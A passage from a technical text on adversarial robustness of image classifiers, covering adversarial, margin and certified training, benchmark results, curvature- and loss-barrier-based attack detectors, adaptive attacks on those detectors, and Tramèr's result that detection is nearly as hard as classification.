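Breaking a region into pieces would not make the classifier more robust. The classifier would have to give another label to the inputs between the pieces, which would add to the boundary without removing any of it. Inputs that stay in the region would be no farther from the boundary than before, and some would be nearer. A defence has to move the boundary away from the data or recognise inputs that have crossed it.

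### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. It looks for the weights that minimise the average, over training images x with correct labels y, of

max L(x + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss. An attack raises the loss by choosing r, and training lowers it by changing the weights. With two classes, the exact maximum would reveal whether the label can change within ε, which is NP-hard to decide. In practice, training therefore uses a few steps of projected gradient descent. With ten steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

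For a linear classifier, the maximum is easy to find. If the correct label leads by s, the worst perturbation of size ε lowers the lead by ε times the dual norm of the weights. The lead stays positive exactly when the distance to the boundary, s divided by that dual norm, is larger than ε. Ordinary training can reduce the loss on a correctly classified image by multiplying all the weights by ten, which doesn't move the boundary. Under adversarial training, the same change increases the loss if the boundary is closer than ε, because the worst-case lead is already negative and becomes more negative.

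Paiton and colleagues found a flatter and more distant boundary in a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. That network classified 90.83% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.25% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Robust training can lower ordinary accuracy, as a small example shows. Suppose each image has one strong cue, equal to +1 or −1, that points to the correct class 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 faint cues, each with a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the correct class and random noise of standard deviation 1. The sum of the faint cues has mean 200 and standard deviation 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. But an l-infinity change of 0.04 can reverse every faint mean, which reduces this accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Robust training should therefore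 produce a classifier that relies on the strong cue, with ordinary accuracy 2.7 points lower.

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that no classifier can avoid this kind of trade-off on a task much like this one. But whether the trade-off exists depends on the data. For the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, a boundary halfway between the spheres is both perfectly accurate and robust.

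### A separate margin for each image

Adversarial training uses the same ε for every image, however far that image is from other classes. Ding and colleagues (2020), in *MMA Training*, instead try to increase each image's own boundary distance d(x), which they call its margin. For a correctly classified image the objective is to minimise

max(0, d_max − d(x)),

so an image stops counting once its distance reaches the cap d_max. For a misclassified image, training minimises the ordinary loss.

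Although the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is found by a search, training can increase it by lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, z. Let F be the correct label's lead, which is zero at z. If a weight update raises F at z by a small amount s, z is now inside the region, and the boundary has moved out by about s divided by the dual norm of F's gradient at z. In l2, if the gradient has length 4, raising the lead by 0.2 moves the boundary by about 0.05. Lowering the loss at z amounts to adversarial training with a different ε for each image.

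The objective contains no curvature term, but repeated updates should still tend to flatten the boundary where it bulges towards an image, because the nearest boundary point, z, is likely to be on the bulge. The method depends on how well the attack finds z. If the attack finds a more distant crossing instead, training pushes the boundary back in the wrong place.

### Flattening the loss

The curvature regularization of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019) works without an attack. It adds to the ordinary loss a penalty proportional to

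‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where h is a small step and z is a unit vector along the signs of the loss gradient at x. If the loss is flat along z, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. Each update needs only one gradient more than usual before the network adjusts its weights.

To see why flatness helps, let g be the length of the loss gradient at x and let ν be the largest curvature of the loss nearby. A perturbation of length t raises the loss by at most gt + νt²/2. The label cannot change while the correct class has a probability above one half, which means while the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69. If the loss at x is c below that value, the boundary distance is at least

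(√(g² + 2νc) − g) / ν.

For g = 1 and c = 0.5, this lower bound is 0.125 when ν = 48 and 0.25 when ν = 8, and it approaches 0.5 as ν goes to zero. Reducing the curvature cannot raise the bound beyond c/g, so a network whose loss is steep but has no curvature can still have its boundary very close to the data, as linear classifiers do. The penalty also acts on the curvature of the loss in one direction, which controls the curvature of the boundary only indirectly.

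### Training for certificates

Adversarial training tends to underestimate the inner maximum, because the attack can miss the worst perturbation. Certified training propagates bounds through the layers and computes the loss from the smallest lead that the bounds allow, which overestimates the maximum. If that lead is positive, the label provably stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε.

The overestimate can make certified training penalise a network for a failure that can't happen. In the small network with two hidden units from the discussion of bound propagation, for example, intervals gave a lower bound of −0.75 on the lead, although the true minimum was 0.25. Certified training therefore pushes the weights towards functions that simple bounds describe more tightly, with more ReLUs that stay on or off throughout the ball. If every ReLU does, the network is affine in the ball, and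 any boundary between two classes there is flat. Functions that are easier to bound tend to fit photographs less well.

The table compares one CIFAR-10 network per method, under l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The first three robust figures come from Croce and Hein's tests with AutoAttack, so they are upper bounds. The range in the last row comes from Kaulen's verification runs.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
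|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues, 2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Margin maximization | 84.4% | 41.4% |
| Curvature regularization | 83.1% | 38.5% |
| Certified training | 57.2% | 35.5–36.8% |

The networks differ in size and design, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence about the methods. Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by much more than that. The drop is smaller for perturbations of 2/255, where the network that did best on certification had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%.

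### The best robust accuracy so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 networks from the RobustBench ranking and compares their ordinary accuracy with that of undefended networks. The table gives the most robust network in each category. The last column shows how far that network's ordinary accuracy falls below the best undefended result on the same images.

| Images | Norm and size | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Shortfall |
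|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 12.2 points |

All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small deviations of its internal features from their average. As of July 2026, RobustBench listed no network newer than 2024, so these were still its records.

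Even in the best CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack finds a boundary within 8/255 of about one in five correctly classified images. The share is similar for ImageNet at 4/255 and two in five for CIFAR-100. Each figure applies to one norm and one perturbation size, and Scionis and colleagues found that rankings change with both.

Part of the shortfall comes from differences in network design. For 90 of the 186 networks, Bunzel found the ordinary accuracy of an undefended network of exactly the same design. In these pairs, the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 in l-infinity, 4.0 in l2, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. Bunzel also gives averages that include approximate matches, but the one for CIFAR-100 looks unreliable because Bunzel compares the leading network with 95.34%, which is the matched design's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

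The shortfall in robust networks' ordinary accuracy has shrunk over time. The average ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can reduce the shortfall further. MixedNUTS, which does this, has the smallest shortfall of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in the l-infinity category, at 4.3 points.

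### Detecting an attack from the curvature

A detector is meant to identify altered images without changing the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues proposed one that uses the boundary's tendency to bulge towards photographs. If the boundary were the surface of a ball, a photograph would sit just outside it, and the surface would curve away from the photograph on all sides. A minimal perturbation would push the photograph just inside the ball, where the same surface would curve around it. The average of the principal curvatures should therefore be negative near an original image and positive near an adversarial one.

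The detector works as follows:

1. For each rival class, let F be its logit minus the logit of the assigned label, and let G be the matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures.
2. Draw random unit vectors v and average vᵀGv over them, which estimates the average curvature.
3. Average the result over the rivals, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.
4. For a flagged image, return the rival with the largest positive curvature as the probable original label.

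To make this practical for photographs, the detector evaluates G at the image itself instead of searching for the nearest boundary point, and it computes only products of G with vectors, since the full matrix would have more than 22 billion entries. The detector needs no training on adversarial images.

On CIFAR-10, the average curvature had the expected sign for 97% of original images and 96% of adversarial ones with LeNet, and for 94% and 93% with NiN. On ImageNet, with perturbations from DeepFool, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet at the best threshold. With the threshold at zero, it recovered the correct label for 92% of adversarial images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. These results don't depend on whether the curvature formula is exactly right, since a detector only needs a number that differs between original and adversarial images.

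The signal is local, however, and accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times as long. They suggested using this detector alongside others, which they expected to handle larger perturbations.

### Detecting an attack from a loss barrier

Vrabel and colleagues based a detector on their finding that the loss rises much higher on a straight line from a photograph to an adversarial image than on a line between two photographs. They choose one low-loss reference image for each class. For a new image, the detector takes the reference for the label the network assigned, computes the loss at points along the line between the two images, and appends the new image's logits in descending order to these loss values. A nearest-neighbour classifier then compares this list with those of known original and adversarial images.

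The table gives the accuracy for a VGG-16 network, next to that of the best of five other detectors on the same benchmark. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, and BIM and PGD repeat similar steps many times.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, loss barrier | CIFAR-10, best other | CIFAR-100, loss barrier | CIFAR-100, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
| BIM | 95.2% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
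| PGD | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

Vrabel and colleagues report that their method beats the others on the two more advanced attacks. This is true except for DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where an older detector does better. They also tuned one classifier for all five attacks, which put their method at a disadvantage because the benchmark tuned the others for each attack separately.

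They attribute the weak result on FGSM to the way it raises the loss for the correct class without targeting any particular wrong one. The altered image may then not settle firmly in its new class, making the barrier less distinct. The same should apply to BIM and PGD, but on CIFAR-10 the detector does about as well on these as on the advanced attacks. Their many steps may move an image far enough into the wrong region to produce a clear barrier.

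### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks in these tests try only to change the label. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to get past it, for instance by minimising

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ) + c′·D(x + δ),

which is Carlini and Wagner's objective with an extra term D for how suspicious the detector finds the image. A high detection rate on attacks that ignore D doesn't reveal how many images could lower it.

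To evade the curvature test, an attacker can move the image farther past the boundary, where the test was less accurate in Fawzi and colleagues' experiment. To evade the barrier test, the attacker needs an image in the wrong class with low loss on the straight line to the reference image. Balasubramanian and colleagues' blind spots have this property when the reference is the image their search started from. A search that started from a reference photograph of a goose and moved towards a terrier would probably produce an image that looks like the terrier, has the label "goose" and has almost no barrier on the line the detector checks. The attacker would need to know or guess the reference image.

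Many detectors have failed in this way. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them in 2017, and Vrabel and colleagues note that most defences are easy to fool with attacks designed specifically for them.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, a defence that may reject altered images can withstand changes at most twice as large as the best defence that must label them correctly.

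Call a detector robust at an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and gives every input within ε of x either the correct label or a rejection. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, since otherwise a detector could succeed by rejecting everything. From such a detector one can build a classifier that withstands every change of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input x′, and return its label if it gives one.
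2. If it rejects x′, search for any input within ε/2 of x′ that it accepts, and return that input's label.

Suppose x′ is an altered version of x at distance at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different input, but that input is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is within ε of x. Since the detector accepts this input and is robust up to ε, the input's label is correct.

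For example, let the original image be the point 0 on a line, with correct label A. The detector labels points up to 1 as A, rejects those between 1 and 8, and labels points from 8 onwards as B, so it is robust for changes of less than 8. Let the search radius be 3.9, just under half of 8. If an attacker moves the image to 3.9, the search covers points from 0 to 7.8, where the only accepted points have label A. If the attacker moves it to 4.5, the search covers points from 0.6 to 8.4 and could return B.

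The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2, let a detector reject every input that has a different label within ε/2 of it. In other words, it rejects inputs too close to the decision boundary. Take an altered image x′ within ε of x that this detector accepts. The midpoint between x and x′ is at most ε/2 from each. It has the correct label because the classifier is robust at x, and it has the same label as x′ because the detector accepted x′. The label of x′ is therefore correct. (Tramèr states this for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint, which the l0 count doesn't always provide.)

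In exchange for the extra distance, this detector rejects ordinary images near the boundary. If built from the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, it would cover changes of up to 16/255 but correctly accept at most about 75% of unaltered images, whereas the network classifies 93.6% of them correctly.

Neither construction is practical, because each has to search a ball in the input space, but both use the original model and need no more training data. Tramèr argues that data, not computing time, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the models still fail on some new ones. So if a detector does far better at ε than the best classifiers do at ε/2, either it implies a breakthrough in classification or its results are wrong.

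Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied such a breakthrough. A detector's total failure rate is at most the sum of the share of clean images it rejects, the share of attacks it misses and the network's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so the claimed robust accuracy was at least 56% for l2 changes of up to 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had only 10% accuracy at a distance of 2. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against attacks designed to evade them, and many failed completely in later tests.

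Certified results, which do not depend on the strength of an attack, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those sizes, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

The theorem also implies that if no classifier can withstand changes of size ε on some kind of data, no detector can withstand changes of size 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the second size as ε/2, which doesn't follow from the theorem.) Limits on classifiers based on concentration of measure therefore apply to detectors at twice the distance. Hardness results about computing time don't carry over, because the classifier constructed in the proof is allowed an unlimited search.

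### When the boundary is too far away

All these methods treat a larger boundary distance as better, but there is a limit to how large it should be. The label has to change somewhere on the straight line between two images with different labels, so the boundary distances of the two images add up to at most the distance between the images.

The reported results for one detector in Tramèr's survey exceed this limit. On handwritten digits, they implied at least 74% robust accuracy for l2 changes of up to 8.9, but the average digit has an image of a different digit closer than that. Suppose a genuine 8 lies within 8.9 of a 3. To be robust at the 3, the detector must label the 8 as a 3 or reject it, but to be accurate it must label it as an 8. It can't do both, so the attack used to get the reported figure must have missed very simple changes.

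A boundary can also be too far from the training images even when the data contain no contradiction. Suppose inputs are points on a line, the true class is A above 0 and B below it, and the training set has a B at −1 and an A at 3. A boundary at 0, the true border, is only 1 unit from the B. Moving it to 1 puts both training points 2 units away, which is the largest margin possible. But the classifier then labels everything between 0 and 1 as B, although the true class there is A. If someone moves the B from −1 to 0.5, the classifier still labels it B even though its true class is now A.

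This is the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues described, and it explains why the digit classifier with provable robustness at 0.4 often disagreed with people about digits altered within that limit. Adversarial training can cause the same mistake if ε is so large that some perturbed images truly belong to another class, because the model is still trained to give them the original label. Measuring robust accuracy would not expose the error, since any change in the predicted label within ε counts as a failure.

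Choosing a smaller ε for all images does not fully solve the problem, because the distance at which the true class changes depends on the image and on the direction of the perturbation. Paiton and colleagues show two altered images that fooled their adversarially trained network. One is a ship that, after a perturbation of length 1.12, has wheel-like shapes and could pass for a car at first glance. The other is a horse that is still clearly a horse after a perturbation of length 1.2. Training with an ε of 1.15 would push the network to label the first image "ship" and would still allow the mistake on the second.
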